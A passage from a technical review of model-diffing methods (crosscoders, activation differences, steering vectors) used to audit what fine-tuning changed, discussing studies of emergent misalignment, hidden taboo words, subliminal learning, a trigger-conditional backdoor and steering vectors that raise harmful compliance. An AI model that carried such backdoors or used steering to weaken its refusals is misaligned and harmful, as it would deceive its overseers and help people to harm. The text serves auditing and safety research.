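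In that case, Delta-Crosscoder's best latents are not unique to the fine-tuned model, which would fit the finding that most of them also steer the base model. Fine-tuning may change the direction of the decoder vectors more than their length. The researchers report a typical cosine similarity of around 0.2 between a latent's two decoder vectors, so most of the pairs point in quite different directions. Some of these pairs may belong to dead latents that never moved far from their random starting directions, but ranking the live latents by $\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert$, weighted by how strongly they fire, might be a better way to find the change.

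### Delta-Crosscoder and the Activation Difference Lens

To compare the two methods, Kassem and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the five texts on which a latent fired most, one answer steered strongly towards the latent and one steered strongly away from it. GPT-5.2 had to infer what the fine-tuning was about without hints or questioning the model. The researchers scored the results from 1 to 5 using the rubric from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* and compared them with that paper's published scores for the lens.

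The scores were similar for emergent misalignment and false facts. Both methods got full marks for taboo words, and the lens did better on the love of cats. The taboo result hardly distinguishes the methods, because agents without the lens had done very well on those models too.

It is hard to say which method the comparison favours. The researchers used the lens's best published score for each type of organism, which helps the lens. But the lens study covered 20 models with false facts and Delta-Crosscoder only two, so the scores come from different sets of models. GPT-5 read the lens's results, while the newer GPT-5.2 read Delta-Crosscoder's.

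Kassem and colleagues attribute the lens's better result on the cat model to its agent, which could question the models, while their own reader saw only a fixed set of results. But the lens study also tested an agent that could ask no questions, and that agent still worked out that the model loved cats. Its scores would have made a fairer comparison. A simpler explanation is that the lens turned the average difference directly into words for cats, whereas Delta-Crosscoder's latents mixed cats with numbers and had little effect when steered.

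Access to the fine-tuning data may be a larger advantage. The lens uses only random web text, while Delta-Crosscoder trains on the fine-tuning data by default, so the five texts given to GPT-5.2 could have come from that data. A reader who has seen some of the fine-tuning documents can easily identify their subject.

The researchers did retrain without this data for emergent misalignment and the Kansas vote. The latents had much the same effects, but in the Kansas model even negative steering produced claims that voters had approved the amendment, so steering controlled the behaviour less cleanly. These runs show the method can work for an outside auditor. But the researchers give no grades for them, and they didn't repeat the cat experiment, where losing the number sequences might matter most.

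In the abstract of *Delta-Crosscoder* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the researchers claim that their method substantially outperforms baselines. In the longer paper, they write that it substantially outperforms only the SAE-based baselines and matches the others, which is closer to what the scores support.

### The missing difference SAE

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices of the Delta-Crosscoder paper include a difference SAE or a transferred SAE. All the baselines that use a dictionary are crosscoders, so the results show that Delta-Crosscoder is a better crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, but not that the method needs to be a crosscoder. Kumar compared a difference SAE with a plain crosscoder two months later but left out Delta-Crosscoder, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a direct comparison.

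The researchers also changed several things at once and didn't test the delta loss, the masking or the model-written texts separately. The crosscoder with designated shared features comes closest to this, since it reserves latents but has no delta loss. It recovered six organisms instead of ten, which suggests reserving latents is not enough. But if it was trained without the model-written texts, their absence could explain some of the gap.

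The evidence for each organism consists of a direction to steer with and a set of texts to read. A difference SAE provides both, but it can't describe each model separately. A crosscoder can, and could in principle use those descriptions to tell a strengthened concept from a new one. None of the ten organisms tests this ability. One could test it by strengthening an existing behaviour in one model of a pair, adding a new behaviour to the other, and checking whether Delta-Crosscoder's decoder vectors distinguish the two.

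An easier check would use the existing models and compare, for each organism, the top latent's $d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}$ with the mean activation difference on the same texts. If the two directions are nearly the same, Delta-Crosscoder has mostly learned the vector that the lens computes by averaging. The refusal latent in the misaligned models is the most likely to add information beyond the average, which would blend it with the misalignment latent.

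## Steering vectors as a description of what fine-tuning changed

If Delta-Crosscoder's best latents turn out to be close to the average activation difference, a researcher could skip the dictionary and describe a fine-tune with single vectors from the start. One way is to compute a vector for a particular concept, such as refusal, in both the base and the fine-tuned model and compare the two. Another is to look for a single vector that reproduces the fine-tuned model's behaviour when added to the base model's activations. Comparing concept vectors has shown that fine-tuning can reuse an existing direction for a new purpose, and single vectors have reproduced a surprising amount of the behaviour of several narrow fine-tunes. But a researcher has to suspect that a concept is relevant before computing its vector, and a vector that reproduces a behaviour doesn't always accurately describe what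 the training did.

### Computing the same concept vector in both models

The usual recipe is the difference of means. Take a set of token positions $D_+$ where the concept is present and a comparison set $D$. For each model $m$, subtract one average activation from the other:

$$v^m = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h^m(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} h^m(x)$$

Both models read the same texts, which gives one vector for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model. Here is an example with invented activations of only two numbers each:

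| Average activation | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the concept is present | (5, 3) | (6, 7) |
| On the comparison text | (1, 2) | (4, 4) |
| Concept vector (the difference) | (4, 1) | (2, 3) |

The cosine similarity of the two concept vectors is

$$\frac{4 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 3}{\sqrt{17}\,\sqrt{13}} \approx 0.74$$

The researcher then swaps the vectors, steering each model with the one from the other, to see whether they still have the same effect.

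This comparison only detects changes that depend on the text. In the table, fine-tuning moved the comparison text by (3, 2) and the concept text by (1, 4). If it had moved both by (3, 2), the two concept vectors would have been identical, because a constant added to every activation cancels in the subtraction. Fine-tuning can therefore add a strong constant shift, of the kind that the Activation Difference Lens detects on unrelated text, without changing any concept vector at that layer.

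A cosine similarity of 0.74 is far above chance, since two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about ±0.016. Estimation noise lowers the figure, but probably not by much if there are enough examples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors computed from 150 pairs of examples had a similarity above 0.95 with a reference vector from 500 pairs on most datasets. Comparing vectors computed from two halves of the examples in the same model would show how much of the drop below 1 is noise.

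### A backtracking vector from a model that doesn't backtrack

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to study backtracking, where a model stops partway through a solution and tries another approach. Models trained to reason at length do this often. The paper compares Llama 3.1 8B with the version that DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning.

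The fine-tuned model generated 300 reasoning traces, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The researchers ran both models on these traces, averaged activations from a window 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking event, and subtracted the average over the whole set. The window usually covers the start of the preceding sentence. They chose it to capture what leads the model to backtrack, and vectors from it worked better than vectors from the event itself.

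At layer 10, the base model's vector and the fine-tuned model's vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Both vectors made the fine-tuned model backtrack to about the same extent, but neither made the base model backtrack.

Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a direction the base model already had. The base model may use it to represent something more abstract, perhaps that an argument is going wrong, and fine-tuning taught the later layers to respond by starting again. Using the Logit Lens, they found that the base model's layer-10 vector doesn't point towards "wait" or "but", which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the vector directly raises the probability of "wait".

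The evidence has some gaps. Random noise also made the fine-tuned model output "wait" more often, although the backtracking vector had a much larger effect. The direction is often active where no backtracking follows, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. Ward and colleagues therefore think the direction is one of several signals, and they call their result an existence proof from a single reasoning model. Their steering score also counts only the words "wait" and "hmm", so it would have missed any self-correction that the steered base model expressed with different words.

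### Refusal shows the opposite pattern

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared truthfulness and refusal vectors in several pairs of base and chat models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They computed the truthfulness vector from true statements and false ones such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and the refusal vector from harmful and harmless requests.

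The truthfulness vectors were very similar in the base and chat models, and a vector from one model could steer the other. The refusal vectors differed between the two models. The chat model's refusal vector could steer the base model, but the base model's had only a limited effect on the chat model.

The base model had the backtracking direction, but the direction didn't affect its behavior. The chat model's refusal direction could affect the base model's behavior, but the base model's own activations on harmful requests pointed in a different direction. One reading is that fine-tuning for reasoning changed what the later layers do with an existing direction, while chat tuning changed which texts activate one. The explanation for chat tuning fits the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. The swap is the more informative part of the method because cosine similarity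 alone wouldn't have distinguished the two cases.

Swapping can also give a partial result. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors that improve a model's mathematical performance and moved them between related models. Vectors trained on an instruction-tuned or mathematics-tuned model gave related base models 28% to 74% of the gain they got from their own vectors. A result like 28% is hard to interpret because the vector may carry part of the right concept, or the receiving model may respond to it less strongly.

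### Measuring drift along known traits

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and control character traits. A persona vector is a steering vector for one trait, such as a tendency to flatter. To measure how far fine-tuning moved a model along that trait's direction, a researcher can compute the average shift in activations from the base model to the fine-tuned model and project it onto the persona vector.

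*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses this idea with seven traits. The researchers compute a unit-length direction $d_t$ for each trait from the model before fine-tuning, then keep those directions fixed. At every checkpoint during training, they project the drift in the average activation onto each one:

$$\Delta p_t = d_t \cdot \big(\bar h^{\text{ft}} - \bar h^{\text{base}}\big)$$

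For a trait direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a shift of (3, 2), the projection is $1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4$. To compare different models, the projection is divided by the length of the base model's average activation, since this length varies by a factor of about 80 across the models studied.

A shift can have a large projection onto a trait direction even if the training data didn't teach the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) uses 50 neutral prompts to compute the average shift for 24 versions of Qwen3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different trait. All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine similarity, mainly because of a common direction that accounted for 52% of each shift's norm. If a trait direction points partly along this common direction, every fine-tune will seem to strengthen the trait.

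Subtracting the shift from a control fine-tune would help. Suppose a copy trained on harmless data of the same format shifts by (2, 1.5). The projection of this shift onto the trait is $1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4$, so only 1.0 of the original 3.4 is due to what was distinctive about the original fine-tuning data.

Traits that are opposites in behaviour need not be opposites in activation space. Even after the researchers removed the common drift from the 24 shifts, the shifts for opposite traits did not point in opposite directions. A negative projection onto a cruelty vector, for example, is therefore poor evidence that a model has become kinder.

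### One vector in place of a whole fine-tune

The more ambitious approach doesn't begin with a concept. It takes one vector for the whole fine-tune, usually the mean activation difference $\bar\delta$, and steers the base model with it. How well this can work depends on how much the shift varies between texts. Imagine two fine-tunes that change the activations on three texts as follows (the numbers are again invented):

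| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune A | (3, 2) | (3, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 2) |
| Fine-tune B | (9, 6) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 2) |

Both have the same average, and a researcher who looked only at that vector couldn't tell them apart. One can measure the difference by dividing the squared length of the average by the average squared length of the shifts:

$$\frac{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2}$$

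A constant vector explains 39/41, or 95%, of the change in fine-tune A and 39/117, or 33%, of the change in fine-tune B. A low share suggests that the fine-tune's effect varies from text to text.

Real fine-tunes fall somewhere between the two. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures the activation shift in models trained to hide a taboo word, with 20 such fine-tunes for each base model. Fine-tuning shifted activations three to five times as far on prompts from the word game as on neutral prompts. The direction could be the same in both cases, but a vector computed from neutral text would be too short to reproduce the shift during the game.

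### When LoRA training learns a single direction

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the best evidence that one vector can be enough to describe what fine-tuning changed. (This is a different Wang from the one who led OpenAI's study of persona latents.) In out-of-context reasoning, a model works out something that its training examples imply but never state. For example, a model trained on the distances between "City 12345" and other cities may be able to name the city and answer questions about it.

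They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on four tasks of this kind. In one, they trained the model to choose always the risky option or always the safe one in a series of scenarios, then tested whether it could describe its own attitude to risk. The other three involved the hidden cities, hidden mathematical functions, and a backdoor that made the model take risks only when a trigger was present.

Training LoRA at a single layer often worked as well as training it at every layer, and it made it easy to see what the training had added. For each task except the backdoor, the researchers recorded the vector that the LoRA layer added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the layer added vectors along nearly the same line even on the unrelated passage.

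This differs slightly from adding a constant vector. Absolute cosine similarity ignores length and sign, so the layer's output could still be large on some tokens, small on others and reversed on a few. To test whether this matters, the researchers extracted one fixed vector from the LoRA layer and used it for steering. On the functions task, the vector matched LoRA when added in early layers, but its results varied more and generalised less well.

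The researchers also trained steering vectors from scratch on the same data. On the three tasks without a backdoor, these vectors did at least as well as LoRA. For the cities and functions tasks, though, the researchers added the vector only to the tokens of the code name. They therefore chose in advance where the vector would act, which is a large part of what a fine-tune normally has to learn.

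The vectors were also not unique. Retraining with a different random seed gave vectors with low cosine similarity to the earlier ones, and they were hardly more similar to the obvious candidate, the real concept's activation minus the code name's. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. On one general instruction-following task, its steering directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.01 to 0.03 with the directions LoRA learned, although the methods produced similar behaviour on most tasks. A trained vector can therefore substitute for a fine-tune without pointing in the direction the fine-tune moved the model.

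### Learning to love cats from numbers

Subliminal learning is a natural candidate for a one-vector explanation, because the training data contains nothing about the trait the model learns. In Blank, Bhatia and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the teacher is a model instructed by a system prompt to love something, such as cats. The teacher writes number sequences, and the researchers remove any that refer to cats. They then use LoRA to fine-tune a student, which is a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences.

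They compute one vector for what the prompt does to the teacher and another for what fine-tuning does to the student:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{base}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h^{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{ft}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h^{\text{base}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here $s_{\text{trait}}$ and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ are the two system prompts and $x$ is a request for numbers. The first vector compares one model under two prompts, and the second compares two models under the same prompt. The cosine similarity between them rose steadily during training, but it stayed around 0.1 for a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

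The researchers then tested whether each vector was sufficient and necessary. Steering the original model with the student's vector made it express the trait much more often. Replacing the student's component along that vector with the original model's removed more than half of the trait. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers left almost nothing for a student to learn. Steering a teacher with that vector passed the trait on even without a prompt about it.

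This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5 7B, the more an animal's steering vector could shift the original model's preferences, the more the trained student came to prefer that animal (correlation 0.752). Subliminal learning didn't occur for the four animals whose vectors had no effect. Peacocks were initially an exception, because the vector worked but the student hadn't learned the preference after two passes through the data. After ten passes, the student had learned it.

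The explanation is incomplete, as Blank and colleagues acknowledge. In Qwen, adding the student's vector doesn't fully reproduce the love of cats, and removing the vector doesn't fully eliminate it. The phrase "a single vector" also slightly oversimplifies the Qwen test, because the listed settings take a vector from layer 10 and add it at every layer. The effect also depends on how the student is trained, since training all the weights instead of using LoRA didn't transfer the preferences in any of the three models they tried.

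Even so, the study suggests why the lens did well on its cat-loving model and Delta-Crosscoder did relatively badly. If fine-tuning mainly adds one vector to every activation, averaging the activation differences is a nearly ideal way to find it, while a dictionary can only spread that vector across several latents or mix it with something else.

### A vector more harmful than its fine-tune

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models to write insecure code and tried to reproduce the resulting misalignment with steering vectors. They ran each original model and its fine-tuned version on 6,000 coding requests with the answers removed. To get one vector per layer, they averaged the activation difference over the tokens of each request, then over all requests, so that long requests wouldn't count more than short ones.

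They added the vectors to the original model at a few layers and three times their natural length. For the largest model in the Qwen3.5 family, this meant layers 22 to 25 of 64, while the model read the prompt and began its answer. The percentages below are the share of coherent, harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with vectors |
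|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.00% | 19.81% | 23.32% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.32% | 13.42% | 19.81% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.00% | 11.50% | 18.21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.60% | 21.73% | 57.51% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.88% | 1.92% | 11.18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.24% | 0.64% | 20.45% |

Cao and colleagues emphasise the safety risk because the vectors caused more harm than the fine-tuning did in every model. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the effect seems to depend on the insecure code.

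But a vector that changes a model's behavior more than fine-tuning did is a poor description of the fine-tuning. On this benchmark, fine-tuned Llama gave fewer harmful answers than the original, while steering with the vectors produced harmful answers to a fifth of the requests. An auditor who trusted the vectors would have reported a problem that the fine-tuned model didn't show on the same test. The vectors also missed much of what the fine-tuning taught. Fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B often put unwanted code into its harmful answers, scoring 40 out of 100 on a measure of this, while the steered model scored 11.

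The effect of steering depends heavily on its strength. In a separate test on Qwen3.5 27B, the vectors at their natural length produced harmful answers to one of 313 requests (0.32%). This rose to 37% at 2.5 times their length, and by five times the model was mostly incoherent. The effective strength in the main experiment was probably even larger. Each layer's vector is the total shift accumulated by that layer, and the residual stream carries additions forward. If the vectors for neighbouring layers are similar, adding them at four consecutive layers multiplies the shift by about four, and also tripling their length multiplies it by about twelve.

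The test may also favour the vectors. StrongREJECT measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment usually means malicious answers to ordinary questions. Cao and colleagues cite work that distinguishes the two. They also cite earlier studies in which even random vectors weakened refusal, so part of their result could be a loss of refusal caused by adding large vectors. A random vector of the same length would have been a useful second control.

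### Constant vectors and conditional behaviour

A constant vector can't describe a change that happens only on some texts, such as fine-tune B in the earlier example, which moved one text by (9, 6) and left the others alone. A steering vector can still describe a backdoor, as the backdoor task in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* shows.

The researchers trained one fixed vector and added it to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. On new prompts like those in training, the steered model took risks when the trigger was there and played safe otherwise, with nearly perfect accuracy. (It couldn't report that it had a backdoor, which was the out-of-context part of the task, but neither could the LoRA model.)

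The likely explanation lies in attention, the part of the model that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The last token produces a query, each earlier token $t$ produces a key, and their dot product determines how much the last token takes from token $t$. Leaving out normalisation, adding a vector $v$ to the last token's activation $h$ changes this score to

$$\big(W_Q (h + v)\big) \cdot \big(W_K h_t\big) = \big(W_Q h\big) \cdot \big(W_K h_t\big) + \big(W_Q v\big) \cdot \big(W_K h_t\big)$$

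The vector $v$ is the same on every prompt, but the last term also depends on the earlier token. It can be large when that token belongs to the trigger and small otherwise, so a fixed vector can make the model attend to the trigger when it is present. To check this, the researchers replaced the steered model's queries at the last token with the base model's. The backdoor stopped working when they replaced the queries at every layer. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

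*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) finds something similar in ordinary fine-tuning. It studies caving, in which a model gives in to a cue in the prompt that points to a particular answer. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B caved at a rate of 0.18. The researchers computed the average shift from fine-tuning on prompts without any cue, then added it to the base model without rescaling it. On other questions, caving rose to 0.87 or 0.88, depending on the layer. A random vector of about the same length left it at 0.17 or 0.18. The base model was already capable of the cue-dependent behaviour, and a constant shift was enough to turn it on.

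Cosine similarity can be misleading. In the same study, a shift vector computed on general prompts instead of multiple-choice questions had a similarity of about 0.7 with the effective vector but raised caving only to 0.28. At 0.7, about half of the effective vector's squared length is perpendicular to the new vector, and that missing part evidently mattered.

So we can only tell what the average shift leaves out by steering with it and testing the behaviour in question. Adding a constant vector should not be able to reproduce a conditional change if the base model has no mechanism for the vector to activate. Facts that differ from one subject to the next are a plausible example, but these studies don't test which changes steering can and can't reproduce for this reason.

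### What changing the weights can do that steering can't

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) proves that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions. The proof concerns one block of a model, which outputs $x + F(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $F(x)$ is the features computed from it. The paper's form of steering is more flexible than adding a fixed vector, because it multiplies the block's output by a learned matrix, so the size of the change depends on the activation.

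A one-number version of their example shows the idea. Let the block compute $x + F(x)$, where $F$ is ReLU, so that an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of −1 gives −1. The possible changes are:

| Change | Output for $x = 1$ | Output for $x = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning rescales the features by $a$ | $1 + a$ | $-1$ |
| Steering rescales the whole output by $b$ | $2b$ | $-b$ |
| A fixed vector adds $c$ | $2 + c$ | $-1 + c$ |

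Suppose fine-tuning sets $a = 3$, which gives outputs of 4 and −1. Neither rescaling the whole output nor adding a fixed vector can match both, because rescaling would need $b = 2$ for the first input and $b = 1$ for the second, and the vector would need $c = 2$ for the first and $c = 0$ for the second. Changing $a$ can't match a rescaling by 2 either, because that rescaling gives 4 and −2, and no value of $a$ makes the second output −2.

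The proof assumes that fine-tuning changes only how the block combines its features. Real fine-tuning can also change the features and the attention layers. The result shows that steering isn't equivalent to fine-tuning in general, but it doesn't establish whether a steering vector will reproduce a particular fine-tune.

The researchers' results are encouraging for fixed vectors. In one version of their method, they trained a single fixed vector for every layer. Across six tasks, such as school mathematics and reading comprehension, its average accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower than full fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.7 points lower on a small Gemma model. The largest gap was 11.8 points, for Qwen3 4B on a task with long nested lists of operations. A learned matrix did better, coming within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average.

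These vectors were trained to do well on a task, which is easier than reproducing a fine-tuned model's behaviour in detail. Two models can reach the same accuracy and still make different mistakes or treat unrelated prompts differently. For model diffing, a better test would measure how much of the KL gap the vectors recover on both the fine-tuning data and ordinary text, as Dumas and colleagues did for dictionaries.

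### Finding changes that nobody named

To compute a backtracking vector, Ward's group had to suspect that backtracking was important, define it and have GPT-4o find examples. Persona vectors likewise cover only traits that someone chose in advance. The mean activation difference needs no such list, but it combines everything that changed into one vector. A crosscoder doesn't need a list either, and it gives many candidate changes, each with texts that activate it.

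*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* trained a crosscoder on the same two models that Ward's group used, so it shows what a crosscoder can add. From its 32,768 latents, the researchers picked the 50 that most increased the estimated probability of "wait" and the 50 that most reduced it. The second group was more interesting, because steering with its latents made the model return to its first approach, express uncertainty or recall loosely related knowledge. One latent could make the model wrap up or keep going, depending on the sign of the steering. A backtracking vector would probably blend several of these effects or miss them.

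The researchers still needed a hypothesis to use the crosscoder, since they used the word "wait" to choose 100 latents out of thousands. Their steering demonstrations came from a single example problem. In a larger test, they steered with four latents, one at a time, on 100 mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed near the original 81% for three of them and fell to 61% for the fourth, while the answers became 21% to 45% longer. These results show that the latents have an effect, but not that they account for what reasoning training changed.

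A crosscoder could also miss the change that Ward's group found. The backtracking direction exists in both models at layer 10, so a crosscoder trained there might well classify it as shared. The models differ in how their later layers respond to it, and swapping a vector between the models tests that difference directly.

None of the five main steering-vector studies covered here compares steering vectors with a crosscoder. The Ward, Blank, Cao and Adila groups didn't train one, and Wang and colleagues mention crosscoders only as related work. Kassem's group compared a Delta-Crosscoder latent with a persona vector for evil, but didn't test whether the persona vector would have worked just as well.

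*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) studies one fine-tune with both steering and an SAE. The SAE was an ordinary one trained on activations from both models, not a crosscoder. A linear probe could tell the two models' activations apart with over 90% accuracy, and steering partly reversed the change in behaviour. The SAE broke the change down into separate latents. Of the 20 latents whose activity changed most, eight had become less active, and none of those eight was among the 20 most active latents in the fine-tuned model. A steering vector might well include these decreases, but it wouldn't show them separately.

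Much of the material for a direct comparison on backtracking already exists. One could train a crosscoder at layer 10, find the latents whose decoder directions are closest to Ward's vector, and steer the fine-tuned model with each latent and with the vector. If one latent matched the vector's effect, the two methods would have found the same thing. If matching it took several latents, each with a different effect on the reasoning, that would support Ward and colleagues' suspicion that their direction is only one part of the mechanism.

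## Comparing models with different architectures

The comparisons so far have all paired a model with a further-trained version of itself. An auditor may instead want to compare a new model with another company's, or with an older model of a different design. Most of the simpler methods don't work on such pairs, so the case for using a crosscoder is strongest here. In 2026, a redesigned crosscoder found some real differences in how open models handle politics and copyright, among thousands of latents with no obvious bearing on behaviour. Simpler methods can also make two unrelated models comparable, but nobody appears to have tested whether they find differences as well as a crosscoder does.

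### Why subtraction stops working

An activation has 2,880 numbers in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 4,096 in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, so subtracting one from the other is impossible. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both use 4,096, but the subtraction is still meaningless because training gives each model its own coordinates. For example, if one model stores a concept as (1, 0) and another stores the same concept as (0, 1), the difference is (1, −1), which is longer than either activation even though the concept is the same.

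A transferred SAE fails for the same reason. Its encoder directions are only meaningful for activations like those it was trained on. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives this limit as a reason for using crosscoders. Mean activation differences and transferred steering vectors also need common coordinates, though comparing the models' answers does not. A crosscoder still works because its vectors for the two models can differ in dimension and don't have to use the same coordinates.

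The models must still read the same text, but their tokenizers may split it differently. One model may read "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, from February 2026, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken go through both token sequences together. If the next token on each side spells the same text, they pair the activations of those two tokens. If not, they add tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until the two sides match, then pair the activations of the last token on each side. In this example they pair "1989" with "9", since the activations at "9" can include information about "198" through attention.

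The procedure reached the end of more than 99% of 1,000 test texts for both pairs of models studied. Most failures were chats with curly quotation marks, emoji or other special characters. However, the procedure skips special tokens, which probably include the chat template. Many of the chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B fired mainly on template tokens, so this kind of training may miss part of what makes two chat models behave differently.

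### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken call their design the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. Before training, they divide the dictionary into a set $A$ for the first model, a set $B$ for the second and a shared set $S$. Each model's reconstruction uses only its own set and the shared one:

$$\hat h^{A} = \sum_{j \in A \cup S} f_j\, d_j^{A} + b^{A}, \qquad \hat h^{B} = \sum_{j \in B \cup S} f_j\, d_j^{B} + b^{B}$$

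This is the same as fixing the second model's decoder vectors at zero for every latent in $A$, and the first model's at zero for every latent in $B$. An ordinary crosscoder will use a latent's decoder vector for the second model whenever that reduces the second model's error, so a latent for something only Qwen represents can drift towards something Llama represents too. A latent reserved for Qwen has no Llama vector to adjust, so Llama's reconstruction error can't move it towards a shared meaning. The design may not remove all of the competition, because the reserved and shared latents seem to count towards the same limit of 200 active latents per token.

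Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the new design on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were in only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of those 102 than either an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. All three designs learned these concepts later than the shared ones, but the new design had the shortest delay. It also tended to produce more false positives. The researchers think this is a good tradeoff for safety work, since an auditor can discard a false positive but can't investigate a latent that was never found.

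The false positives are a serious problem, though, because a latent's place in a reserved set is not evidence that the other model lacks the concept. In an ordinary crosscoder, a decoder vector near zero at least results from training, even if L1 makes it unreliable evidence. Here the researchers set the vector to zero in advance. If both models have a concept, the crosscoder can still store it twice, once in each reserved set.

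### What the two comparisons found

The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Each dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5% (about 6,550) reserved for each model, and learned from 100 million aligned pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chats. The clearest latents were these:

| Model | Latent | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
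|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda about Tiananmen Square | Answers about Tiananmen that it normally refuses to give |
| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | Nothing clear |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal over copyright | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts song lyrics, mostly inventing them |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | As in Qwen | As in Qwen |

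They also found narrower latents in Qwen for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad, and one in GPT-OSS that makes the model say it is ChatGPT. To measure the effects of the main latents, they steered with each at a range of strengths on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 grade the answers. Adding the American exceptionalism latent steadily raised Llama's grade while the answers stayed coherent, but left Qwen at the lowest grade. The Communist Party latent raised or lowered Qwen's grade and had almost no effect on Llama.

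The steering results are good evidence that these latents control the behaviour in their own models. The DeepSeek result is a weaker replication than it seems, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B.

In Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken present the Communist Party latent as the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests miss, but in their paper they say earlier work on censorship had led them to expect the political latents. The copyright latent is a better example because they hadn't known about that difference between the models.

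These few latents remained after a lot of filtering. In the first comparison, 5,129 of Qwen's reserved latents and 4,133 of Llama's were active and interpretable. From their descriptions, Claude flagged 251 and 351 respectively as possibly harmful or otherwise concerning, so this step could easily have removed harmless differences. Most of the flagged latents concerned violence, hacking, sexual content and other subjects that any company's safety training covers. Both reserved sets had latents for hacking instructions, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules, and both models refused similar requests. These pairs closely resemble the mirrored latents of earlier crosscoders. The researchers suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour in different ways, but acknowledge that the latents could be false positives.

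### Is it better than a standard crosscoder?

The new design and a standard BatchTopK crosscoder differed in which latents they found, but they performed almost identically on the usual measures. Both explained 81.7% of the variance, each had about 5% dead latents, and their latents were equally easy to interpret.

Across five runs of the new design (three with 5% of latents reserved for each model, one with 3% and one with 1%), the Communist Party latent appeared every time and the American exceptionalism latent four times. The latents for Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared twice each. The standard crosscoder was run once and found a broader latent for authoritarian governments and one for American political language, but not one for American exceptionalism. Since one run of the new design also missed American exceptionalism, this is only weak evidence that the standard crosscoder is worse at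 finding it.

The standard crosscoder's two latents ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd by relative decoder norm. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that someone who read only the top 1,310 latents would have missed both. But their main runs reserved about 6,550 latents for each model, and reading that many would have been enough to find them.

They also devised an exclusivity score, which measures whether a latent's effect transfers to the other model. It uses model stitching, which fits a linear map $h^{B} \approx W h^{A} + b$ between the two models' activations. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) had used such maps to move SAEs and steering vectors between models of one family. To compute a latent's exclusivity score, the researchers translate its decoder direction with the map, steer each model with its own version, and have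 Claude rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The score is 6 minus that rating, so 5 means the effect did not transfer.

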